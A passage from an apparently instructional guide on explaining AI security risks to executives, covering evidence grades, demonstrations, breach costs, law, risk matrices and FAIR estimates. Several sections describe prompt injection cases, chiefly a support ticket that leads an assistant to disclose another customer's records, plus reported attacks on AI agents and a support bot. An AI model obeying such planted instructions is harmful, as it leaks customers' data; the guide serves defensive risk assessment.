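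Google searched the same kind of archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions for AI systems to stay away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise may have started from a small number.

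There is better evidence that criminals are interested. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described malicious websites with hidden instructions, including the first attempt it had seen to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The security company Zscaler found sites that try to make AI agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). By October, Barracuda, which sells email security, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

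Some criminals also sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes subscriptions from about $150 a month for tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. But Proofpoint wrote that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation. Its explanation is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

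These findings justify the grade "used by criminals" for hidden instructions in web pages and emails, but they are only evidence of attempts. An engineer who wants to say that the attacks succeed needs a case with a victim. Positive Security points to a possible one, a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, apparently just by asking it to send a password reset link to a different email address. This is a warning to any firm whose support assistant can change accounts, but it is a different attack from hiding instructions in a ticket.

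All of these security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. An engineer can still cite them but should mention this up front, because a sceptical finance chief may raise it.

### Why a vivid story misleads

A listener who can picture an attack will tend to think it likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this kind of error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In a 1982 experiment, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

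The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the forecasters' average estimate for it was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

People sometimes judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a less detailed version of it, an error Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. The chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so it can never exceed the chance of A alone. If an engineer adds five details to a scenario, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, even though each detail may have made the audience more convinced.

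Psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect comes from faulty reasoning and how much from the way people understand the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording of the question matters. In a question about a health survey, 65% of people made the error when asked what percentage of men fitted each description, and 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each one.

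A detailed scenario can also make a risk seem smaller than it is. A product manager may object that a customer is very unlikely to steal a rival's order history through a support ticket. That may be true, but a former employee or a bored teenager could send the same ticket. The firm needs to know the chance that anyone, not just the customer in the scenario, obtains records this way.

The remedy is to write the evidence grade next to the story and to keep the story separate from any estimate of likelihood. If somebody asks how likely the attack is, the engineer should not answer by retelling the story.

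The engineer should also cut details that they cannot demonstrate and that would not change the decision. The attacker's nationality can go, but the entry point has to stay because it determines what the developers could restrict. Extra details also give a listener more to find fault with. In another version of its case study, which doesn't name the bank, Blue41 gives the transfer as €0.01 in a caption and €0.02 in the text. The discrepancy doesn't affect the attack, but an already doubtful listener might wonder what else is wrong.

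### What a live demonstration proves

A demonstration can settle an argument about whether an attack is possible. It proves that the weakness exists in one version of a product, with the access and settings used in the test, but it doesn't show whether criminals know about the weakness or how often they would use it. Because a demonstration is vivid, the audience may overestimate how likely an attack is.

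The engineer has to say what help the attack received. Positive Security's researchers delivered their program through the payment references of two one-cent transfers. But in their video, the person playing the victim repeats some of the attacker's instructions when asking about the transactions, which a real customer would not do. The researchers explained that they were working on a live banking system and were wary of sending too many suspicious transfers. They thought a single transfer might be enough, but the video does not show that.

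Their bank also misunderstood the finding at first, replying that the flaw affected only the user's own session and could not be used against other customers. This is an easy mistake to make when a tester plays both the attacker and the victim. The researchers clarified the point, and the bank fixed the problem two days after their first report.

The tester at the software firm can avoid these difficulties by preparing the demonstration as follows:

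1. Use two test accounts with invented records, one for the attacker and one for the victim, so that the audience can see data pass from one customer to another and no real customer's data appears on the screen.
2. Send the ticket as an outsider would, without special access and without typing anything on the victim's side.
3. Repeat the attack beforehand and report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. A model can respond differently to the same text, and one success in 20 attempts is a different finding from 20 in 20.
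4. Bring a recording. If the attack fails in front of the executive, explain that one failure does not make the product safe.
5. Finish by stating the evidence grade and what the demonstration left out.

### The support assistant's scenario, badly and well

A tester who wants to make an impression might write this:

> It is 2 a.m. on the busiest weekend of the year. Hackers hired by our biggest competitor send our new assistant a disguised ticket. Within minutes, the assistant gives them the entire customer database, and they sell it on the dark web before our staff wake up. By Monday, the story is in every newspaper, our largest customers are cancelling their contracts and the regulator is investigating us. Criminals everywhere already use prompt injection. If we launch the assistant like this, it will happen to us sooner or later.

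The tester obtained one other customer's records, not the whole database. There is no evidence of a gang or a competitor, and the hour and the weekend are unnecessary details. The last two sentences turn a general trend into a prediction about this firm. The story also omits that the assistant can open every customer's records, which is the one fact the product manager could act on.

Before writing a better version, the tester checks what happened after the test. The system closed the ticket as usual and sent no alert. The tester can now write:

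> Someone who wants another customer's data sends us a support ticket containing an ordinary question and an instruction to fetch that customer's records. The assistant can open every customer's records, so it finds the requested ones and includes them in its reply. The other customer sees nothing and we get no alert, so we might first hear of it from a complaint. Our tester demonstrated this before launch with one customer's records. Copying many records this way is possible in principle. We know of no criminal who has used this method on a support assistant. The scenario does not show how likely a leak is.

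The firm will have to keep the second paragraph up to date. If an employee finds such a ticket from a real customer after the launch, the grade changes to "used", even though the story above it stays the same.

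## Stating the consequences in business terms

The tester's scenario shows the product manager how a customer's records could get out, but not what the firm would lose as a result. Engineers often leave out the loss when they write for each other. Oltramari and Kott (2018), in *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk*, studied seclists.org, where security practitioners post about vulnerabilities. They searched the roughly 51,100 posts containing the word "risk" for phrases such as "the risk is that", and analysed 34 posts from 2005 to 2014 that described a particular risk in detail.

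In 78% of the descriptions, the writer named a vulnerability and a way to exploit it. None of the 34 posts described the damage to the business. A few writers used "impact" to mean the opportunity an attacker would gain.

The writers were addressing specialists at other companies, who had little use for an estimate of another company's losses. Oltramari and Kott also excluded formal vulnerability notices, which include a severity rating. Their study therefore can't show what the writers tell their own managers. But the tester's first report had the same form, and a product manager could not have found a cost in it.

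### From a leak to a cost

To estimate the cost of "the assistant can disclose records," the engineer can ask what people at the firm would have to do after a leak and who already tracks the cost of that work. Job titles vary between firms, but the table shows a typical arrangement.

| Kind of loss | After a leak through the support assistant | Who has the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | Specialists search the logs to find out whose records went out, and developers change the assistant | The CISO for investigators' rates; the engineering manager for developers' time |
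| Notices and compensation | The firm writes to the affected customers, answers their calls and offers credits | The head of legal for who must be told; the head of support for the cost of calls; the finance chief for credits |
| Lost customers and contracts | Some customers cancel or do not renew | The head of sales for contract values and renewal dates |
| Legal and regulatory action | Lawyers respond to a regulator or to a customer's claim, and the firm may pay a settlement or a fine | The head of legal |
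| Interrupted service | The firm switches the assistant off, and employees answer the tickets | The head of support for the cost per ticket |
| Delay to the product | Features that depend on the assistant come out late | The product manager for the schedule; the finance chief for expected revenue |

Narrow questions get better answers than "What would a breach cost us?" The CISO probably knows what an outside investigator charges per day and how long the last investigation took. The head of sales knows which customers are due to renew this year and which contracts let a customer leave after a leak.

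The finance chief will look for two mistakes in particular. One is to count a lost contract at its full price, although the firm would also save the cost of serving that customer. The other is to count the delay if the firm postpones the launch to restrict the assistant's access. That delay is part of the cost of the mitigation, and the list should include only delays that the leak causes.

Some of these losses are much more common than others. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* analyses 38,181 US cyber insurance claims with recorded losses, from incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among the closed claims that insurers had broken down by type, almost 70% included response and recovery costs. About 10% included losses from interrupted business, which made up about 22% of the money. Liability to others appeared in 6.4% of claims, with a median of about $22,000 and more than $4.1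 million in the most extreme cases.

The software firm should therefore expect to pay for an investigation after almost any leak. Business interruption matters less for this firm than in the claims, because its employees can answer tickets without the assistant. Much of the interruption in the claims came from ransomware and failures at suppliers. The firm can't use the claims to estimate the cost of losing customers, because Verizon's data leaves out damage to reputation.

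### What the law can add

An engineer should leave legal conclusions to the lawyers but can ask them better questions by knowing the main rules.

If the records concern people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually applies. A company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours, so the lawyers should confirm which applies. A company that holds the data on behalf of business customers must inform those customers, and their contracts may set a shorter deadline. Every US state also has its own notification law.

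The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For some failures, including reporting a breach late, it is half that. For a firm with a turnover of €30 million, a €20 million fine would be two-thirds of a year's sales. A regulator is very unlikely to impose this for a modest leak, because fines have to be proportionate. The regulator considers how serious the breach was, whether the company was negligent and what it did to limit the harm. Negligence should concern the software firm, because the tester's report would show that it knew about the weakness before the launch.

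Data on fines is thin. Verizon found fewer than 50 cases with penalties or fines among its claims, but these were American claims, and legal costs can arrive years after an incident. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a much higher figure, with more than one in five organisations paying a regulatory fine after an incident involving AI tools that employees used without approval. Neither figure is the probability of a fine for the support assistant. An engineer can write "The law allows a fine of up to €20 million. Our lawyers consider a fine of that size very unlikely and have not estimated a likely amount." Adding the €20 million to the expected losses would be misleading.

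Companies listed in the United States also have to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline runs from that judgement, not from the incident's discovery. The rule's future is uncertain. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) predicted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would pay less attention to it because the SEC's chairman doubted its usefulness. In April 2026, five banking and finance associations urged the SEC to rescind or narrow the rule, according to Free Writings & Perspectives (2026). Neither removes the duty to disclose, so a listed company still needs someone who can quickly judge whether an incident is material.

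The EU's AI Act does not normally class the support assistant's job, answering customers' questions, as high-risk, but the firm must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Software that screens job applicants, like the recruiter's system in the example of the CV with hidden instructions, is classed as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems include cybersecurity. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and postponed those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

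Consumer protection law can apply even where no AI law does. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a promise on a website that "only you can see your records" may be deceptive if the firm knows otherwise. A firm's first case over poor security often ends in an order to improve it and pay for outside assessments over many years. The firm's cost estimate should therefore include auditors and staff time, even if there is no fine.

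A company can also be liable for what its chatbot says even without an attack. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a leak, but it gives executives a reason not to rely on blaming the chatbot as a defence.

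Insurance may cover some of these losses. A cyber policy has a deductible, which the company pays itself, and a limit on the total payout. It may also have sublimits, which are lower caps on particular costs. The engineer should ask whoever manages the policy whether it covers a leak through the company's own AI product, and whether launching with a known weakness would affect a claim. The loss list should show the full loss first and any expected payout on a separate line, so that an executive can tell a small loss from a large one that insurance might cover.

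### Published breach costs

Executives often see one number for the cost of a breach, usually from IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the global average at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before, and the US average at $11.5 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, collected the data from 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

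IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains how Ponemon arrives at such figures. For that edition it held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people who knew about the breach, including executives, finance staff and security specialists. They did not hand over accounts. They indicated the cost of each category on a number line, and gave a separate estimate for indirect costs and lost opportunities. Ponemon sorted the costs into four groups:

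- detection and escalation, which includes the investigation and briefings for executives
- notification of customers and regulators
- response after the breach, which includes help desks, lawyers, discounts and fines
- lost business, which includes downtime, departing customers and damage to reputation

IBM extrapolates the value of lost customers, which it acknowledges may introduce errors. It also acknowledges that nobody can calculate margins of error because the sample was not scientific, and it believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The 2025 study covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and the 2026 limits were similar. A leak of a few hundred records to an attacker using the support assistant would be too small for IBM's sample.

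About 21% of the breaches in the 2026 results involved an attack on an AI system, up from 13%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists prompt injection among the most expensive of these attacks, at an average of $5.89 million. A few very expensive incidents could have produced that average, because 21% of 602 organisations is only about 126, and prompt injection accounts for an unstated share of those. The most common causes were more ordinary. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes 27% to compromised plug-ins, applications and the interfaces between programs, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services.

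IBM (2026) put a figure of $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches at the top of its press release. That figure covers attacks in which criminals used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malware, so it does not belong in a report about a weakness in the firm's own assistant.

Insurance claims suggest that a typical loss is far smaller. The median in Verizon's study was $83,000, about one-sixtieth of IBM's average. Three differences help to explain the gap:

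- IBM reports an average, which a few huge losses can pull up, while half of the losses in Verizon's data were below its median. Verizon's average would be in the millions too, but the authors withheld it so that language models would not spread it.
- IBM excludes very small breaches, while Verizon includes any claim with a recorded loss. Verizon does leave out incidents that cost less than the deductible, so the median of all incidents may be lower still.
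- IBM tries to include lost customers, while Verizon counts only what the policies covered, plus the deductible. For an individual company, the true loss may therefore be higher than the claim.

Verizon's median also rose with company size, from about $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million to $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million and $283,000 for larger ones. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers incidents from 2020 to 2024, only 66 of 8,936 claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million. Among larger companies, 56 of 235 did. MLT Aikins (2025) pointed out that those larger companies made 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the total cost. For most firms, then, a loss the size of IBM's average would be extremely unusual.

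Dividing an average by the number of records doesn't solve the problem. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tested a single cost per record on past breaches of the size that IBM's study covers. The resulting estimate had about a 74% chance of being wrong by 100% or more, and about a 37% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten.

Published figures are more useful for finding gaps in a firm's own list. Lost business, together with detection and escalation, made up about 63% of the cost in IBM's 2026 study, so an engineer who has listed only fines and notices has probably missed the larger part of the loss. SecureWorld also reports that breaches contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, against $5.65 million for slower ones. Speed may not explain the difference, since complicated breaches may both take longer and cost more, but the figures are still a reason to tell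 the finance chief that the support assistant sent no alert during the test.

### The support assistant's losses

The software firm can now draw up its own list. The figures in this example are invented. The people involved first have to agree on which leak to price, because a larger one would cost more. They choose one in which somebody uses tickets to obtain the records of 20 business customers before a complaint reveals it. So far, a leak of this size is only possible in principle.

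| Loss | Invented amount | How the firm arrived at it | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response and legal work | $150,000 | $90,000 for investigators and developers, $60,000 for lawyers | CISO, engineering manager, head of legal |
| Notices and credits | $100,000 | $20,000 for letters and calls, and a $4,000 credit for each of the 20 customers | Heads of legal and support, finance chief |
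| Lost contracts | $350,000 | Two of the 20 customers leave, each costing the firm $175,000 in profit | Head of sales, finance chief |
| Total | $600,000 | | |

The first two amounts are based mainly on prices the firm can check. The third is the head of sales' judgement about how customers would react, and it makes up more than half of the total. The tester should explain this before the finance chief notices it.

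The total excludes fines, interrupted service and delays. The lawyers could not estimate a likely fine, and the head of support expects that answering tickets by hand during an interruption would cost little. Nobody has worked out what a delay to later features would cost. The list should include all three, marked as uncounted, or a reader may assume they would cost nothing.

A finance chief who knows Verizon's study may ask why the firm's total is so far above the median of $96,000 for mid-sized companies. This is partly because the study leaves out the cost of lost customers. Without that cost, the firm's figure is $250,000, which is still high for a typical claim. The tester should explain that the firm's estimate is for a leak affecting 20 business customers rather than a typical incident.

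The tester can then add this to the scenario:

> If somebody used support tickets to obtain the records of 20 customers, we estimate it would cost us about $600,000: $150,000 for the investigation and lawyers, $100,000 for notices and credits, and $350,000 in lost contracts if two customers leave. We have demonstrated the attack with only one customer's records. The total does not include a fine, interrupted service or delays to later features, and we have not deducted any insurance payment.

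The product manager can compare $600,000 with other losses the firm worries about, but still needs to know how often such a leak might happen.

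## Estimating how likely the loss is and how large

A $600,000 leak would justify almost any change to the support assistant if it happened every year, but perhaps none if it happened once a century. The tester can express the likelihood as a word such as "unlikely", a cell on a coloured chart, or a numerical range that can be used to estimate the risk in money.

### Probability words

Words are the easiest way to state a probability, but listeners attach very different numbers to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each one was meant to convey. A quarter took "very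 likely" to mean less than 70%.

Among volunteers who saw only the words, 53% of estimates fell outside the official range, even though many of these people could look up the definitions with a click. Showing the numerical range beside the word in every sentence reduced this to 41%. It also lowered the median estimate for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, which is still above the official limit. If a tester calls a leak "very unlikely" without giving a number, a product manager may therefore think the chance is one in three.

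*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again helped. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski) reports similar disagreement from a quiz on probability phrases. The participants were not managers reading about security, but most managers don't even have an official definition of these words to look up.

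A word like "unlikely" also leaves out the time period. If leaks happen once every five years on average, the chance of at least one is about 18% in a single year and about 63% over five years. Two colleagues could therefore disagree about whether a leak is likely only because they have different periods in mind. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event precisely and giving both a word and a numerical range. The tester could write "unlikely in the first year (10% to 25%)", if that is their estimate.

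### Coloured matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell is coloured, usually green, yellow or red, to show how urgently the firm should act. Many companies use matrices because they are quick to fill in and fit on one page.

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox's work that uses a matrix from a military standard. One hazard spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The small spills total 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one. Both hazards arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but the severity scale applies to each spill separately, so the small spills get a medium rating and the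 large one a high rating.

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose a firm's matrix has only two levels each for frequency and severity. A loss is "frequent" if it happens more than once every two years and "severe" if it costs more than $500,000.

| Invented risk | Events a year | Cost of each | Rating | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty billing report | 0.45 | $450,000 | Rare and mild: green | $202,500 |
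| A stolen backup | 0.05 | $700,000 | Rare and severe: yellow | $35,000 |

The matrix ranks the stolen backup first, although the billing report costs the firm nearly six times as much. Both values for the billing report are just below a boundary, and the colour doesn't show this.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Security risks often follow this pattern. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

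It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still sorted the real infections correctly into its low and medium categories, though the risks in the low category differed by a factor of up to 1,000. The researchers could reproduce a wrong ranking only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

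People also find matrices hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 people in the UK compared flood risks. In the first, participants answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly with a standard matrix and 7.2 with a short paragraph of text, which was not a significant difference. In the second, each level on the scales stood for a risk five times as large as the one before. Participants who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 questions right, compared with 7.6 for those who saw labels from 1 to 5.

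The colours in a risk matrix can also bias decisions. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that people who were good with numbers showed this bias most. An executive might therefore pay for a small improvement that moves a risk from red to yellow and refuse a larger one that leaves it in red. The colours may also be wrong. *Risk management*, a JPT article for petroleum engineers, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

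A matrix is still good for a first sorting. If the software firm has 40 findings about its AI products, a small group can place them all on a matrix in a morning and choose a few for a proper estimate. The discussion also helps, because a finding that two colleagues put in different cells is worth investigating. Even Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them. It helps to label the axes with real frequencies and amounts of money, and to avoid using the colours to choose between two expensive changes.

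### The FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known way to express a security risk in money. The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, published by the industry consortium The Open Group, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In its simplest form, FAIR multiplies the number of loss events a year by the cost of each one to get the expected annual loss, which is the average yearly cost of the risk.

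If colleagues cannot estimate a factor directly, they can break it into parts. The frequency of leaks depends on how often someone tries to obtain records and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If the firm expects one attempt every two years and thinks each has a 40% chance of success, it should expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years.

The cost also has two parts. Primary losses come directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating it. Secondary losses come from how other people react. On the software firm's loss list, these include the notices, the credits and the lost contracts.

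FAIR counts an event as a loss only once somebody notices it, and it measures the loss to the organisation rather than to its customers. If an attacker copies a customer's records and nobody finds out, the firm's estimated loss is zero, although the customer may be harmed. Because the support assistant raised no alert during the test, the tester should mention possible harm to customers separately, or an executive could conclude that poor detection saves money.

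*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) adapts the method to AI systems. It distinguishes two ways a system's defences can fail: its access controls may be too weak, or the model may not be accurate or robust enough. The leak at the software firm would require both failures. An engineer estimating the chance of success should consider each separately, because the firm has much more control over its access rules than over the model. The paper also suggests estimating the likely fine by studying how a data protection authority has imposed penalties, then adding it as a secondary loss. That estimate could eventually fill one of the gaps in the firm's list.

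*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected size of the harm and proposes estimating it continually, because it changes with the data, the model and how an organisation uses the system. The software firm should at least repeat its estimate when it replaces the model or gives the assistant a new tool.

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has published a version for AI called *Navigating the New Frontier*. It includes prompt injection among the threats to estimate and lists the kinds of loss to count. An engineer can use it as a checklist, but it gives no worked figures.

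### Asking colleagues for a 90% range

A single number hides how unsure people are. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* therefore recommends asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The tester can get such a range from a colleague as follows:

1. Define the event and the period. "How often would somebody obtain another customer's records through a ticket, on average per year, if we launch the assistant as it is?" is clearer than "How likely is a breach?"
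2. Start with an absurdly wide range. A leak surely costs more than $100 and less than $10 billion. Narrow the range until the colleague begins to hesitate. This makes it harder for them to cling to the first number they thought of.
3. If the colleague has no idea, divide the question. The Open Group's example is the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Somebody who doesn't know could guess that he worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. They could then look up when he died to narrow the range.
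4. Offer an imaginary bet. The colleague can win $1,000 if the true value falls inside their range, or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 in 90% of spins. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 90% sure and should widen the range. If they prefer to bet on their range, it is probably too wide. The right range makes the two bets equally attractive.
5. Test each end in the same way with a wheel that pays 95% of the time.
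6. Write down the reasons and the source of any data. Ask several colleagues separately before they hear each other's answers, and have them discuss the differences afterwards.

A person is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. The tester can check this with 20 questions whose answers the firm already has, such as how many tickets arrived last March or what an outside lawyer charged for a case. A well-calibrated colleague's ranges should contain about 18 of the 20 answers. They would contain 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a score that low suggests overconfidence.

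Overconfidence is common, but changing how estimates are requested can reduce it. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then stated how confident they were. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, considerably better than in earlier studies. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, two minutes of training also significantly reduced overconfidence.

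The 20-question test shows whether a colleague recognises the limits of their knowledge about ticket numbers and legal fees, but they may be much worse at judging how often strangers will attack a new product. They will also get little feedback on that judgement, since a firm may go years without a leak.

### From two ranges to a yearly loss

The software firm's colleagues now settle on two 90% ranges. As with the loss list, all of the inputs are invented.

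- Frequency is 0.05 to 0.8 leaks a year, or from one leak in 20 years to four leaks in five years.
- The loss from each leak is $150,000 to $2.4 million. At the low end, a customer complains early and nobody leaves. At the high end, several large customers cancel their contracts.

The tester assumes that both quantities follow a lognormal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal quantity can't be negative and has a long tail of high values. This suits losses, because most leaks would be fairly cheap and a few would be extremely expensive. The tester also assumes that the two quantities are independent, so how often leaks happen doesn't help predict what each one costs.

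If a is the low end of a range and b is the high end, three formulas describe the distribution:

- median = √(ab)
- σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The median is the value that the quantity exceeds half the time. σ (sigma) measures how widely the logarithms spread, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number 3.29 comes from the bell curve, where the middle 90% of values spans 3.29 standard deviations, 1.645 on each side of the centre. The mean is the ordinary average, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

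| | Leaks a year | Loss per leak |
|---|---|---|
| Low end, a | 0.05 | $150,000 |
| High end, b | 0.8 | $2,400,000 |
| Median | 0.2 | $600,000 |
| σ | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Mean | 0.285 | $856,000 |

The high end of each range is 16 times the low end, so both quantities have the same σ. The median loss matches the $600,000 figure in the firm's loss list.

Multiplying the medians gives 0.2 × $600,000 = $120,000 a year, while multiplying the means gives about $244,000. The means are higher because the high values are further from the middle than the low ones. A leak at the top of the range costs $1.8 million more than the median, while one at the bottom costs only $450,000 less. If the firm suffered three leaks, costing $200,000, $600,000 and $1.8 million, it would have to pay for all three, an average of about $867,000 each, even though the median is $600,000.

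The tester should use the $244,000, which is the expected annual loss, for a budget or a comparison with the cost of a change. The $120,000 is the median of frequency times loss, not the average.

The formulas give an average but do not show what individual years would look like. A Monte Carlo simulation does this by repeating a random calculation many times. For each simulated year, the program:

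1. draws a frequency from its distribution;
2. draws a number of leaks to match that frequency, which is usually zero;
3. draws a cost for each leak and adds the costs together.

Over 100,000 simulated years, the average annual loss would be close to $244,000, but about 78% of the years would have no leak. The executive should hear both facts, because someone who expects to lose $244,000 every year will think the estimate was wrong after a year without one.

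Any given leak also has a 5% chance of costing more than $2.4 million. The chance of a leak that expensive in a given year is about 1.4%, or roughly one every 70 years. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies such simulations to AI and describes two measures for rare, extreme losses. Value at risk is the loss that the firm has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding. For a single leak and a probability of 5%, it is $2.4 million. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond that point, here about $3.6 million. A firm that could survive a $600,000 loss but not a $3.6 million one may care more about expected shortfall than about the average yearly loss.

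### The objection that the numbers are invented

A finance chief may object that the tester has used formulas to make several guesses look like measurements. This is a serious objection for a new kind of attack, because the frequency range comes almost entirely from judgement. The web searches for planted instructions found only a handful of attempts to extract data, and they don't show how often somebody will attack this firm's support assistant.

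The result also depends heavily on that judgement. If the colleagues raise the top of the frequency range from 0.8 to 1.6 leaks a year and change nothing else, the expected annual loss rises from $244,000 to about $422,000. If frequency and cost always rose and fell together instead of being independent, it would be about $497,000. An engineer who reports $244,000 without mentioning this makes the estimate seem far more reliable than it is. The Open Group's rule is that a result should have no more significant digits than its least precise input, which would round $244,000 to $200,000. The unrounded figure is useful only for letting others check the arithmetic.

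The usual reply is that the firm will rely on an estimate anyway. An executive who launches the assistant unchanged has in effect judged that the leaks will cost less than preventing them. Colleagues can correct that judgement only if someone writes it down. If the tester states the ranges, the head of support can point out that customers submit far more suspicious tickets than the tester thought, and the finance chief can replace 0.8 with a number they believe. The Open Group considers an estimate precise enough when more precision would not change the decision. Colleagues can therefore stop arguing about the numbers if every range they find plausible leads to the same choice.

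This reply is convincing as long as the decision maker sees the ranges and the reasons for them. A bare "$244,000" on a slide is as hard to challenge as a red cell. The reply also shows only that the estimate's mistakes are easier to find, not that the estimate is right.

The evidence for quantification is stronger for parts of the method than for the whole. The experiments with probability words are good evidence for adding numbers to those words, and the study of national security officials is good evidence that training reduces overconfidence, but neither tested whether a firm's estimate of its yearly losses was accurate. Krisper recommends replacing matrices with quantitative methods, mainly because matrices have logical faults. That doesn't prove that colleagues can estimate the frequency of a new attack, and Krisper acknowledges that either approach can overlook an important factor.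 Matrices are no better supported, since Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

Some evidence suggests that executives welcome figures in money. The bank's board, for example, understood a trading stoppage once it had a price. But a calculation can also confuse them. *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making* (Modi, Kuzminykh and Ghita, 2023) reviewed 29 papers and articles and found little security information in language that boards understand. It cites a criticism that FAIR usually relies on software and confuses decision makers who don't know the technology well. The tester should therefore leave σ and the simulation out of the conversation unless somebody asks about them.

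The firm can test its own estimates by saving them and comparing them with what happens. One year will show little about the support assistant, because a year without a leak is the most likely outcome even if the estimate is right. But if the firm estimates 30 costs and frequencies that it can later measure, it can count how many of the measured values fall within its 90% ranges. If only 15 do, it should widen its next ranges.

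### Saying it in one sentence

The decision maker needs the average, a sense of how uneven the losses would be, and a warning about the weakest input. The tester can say:

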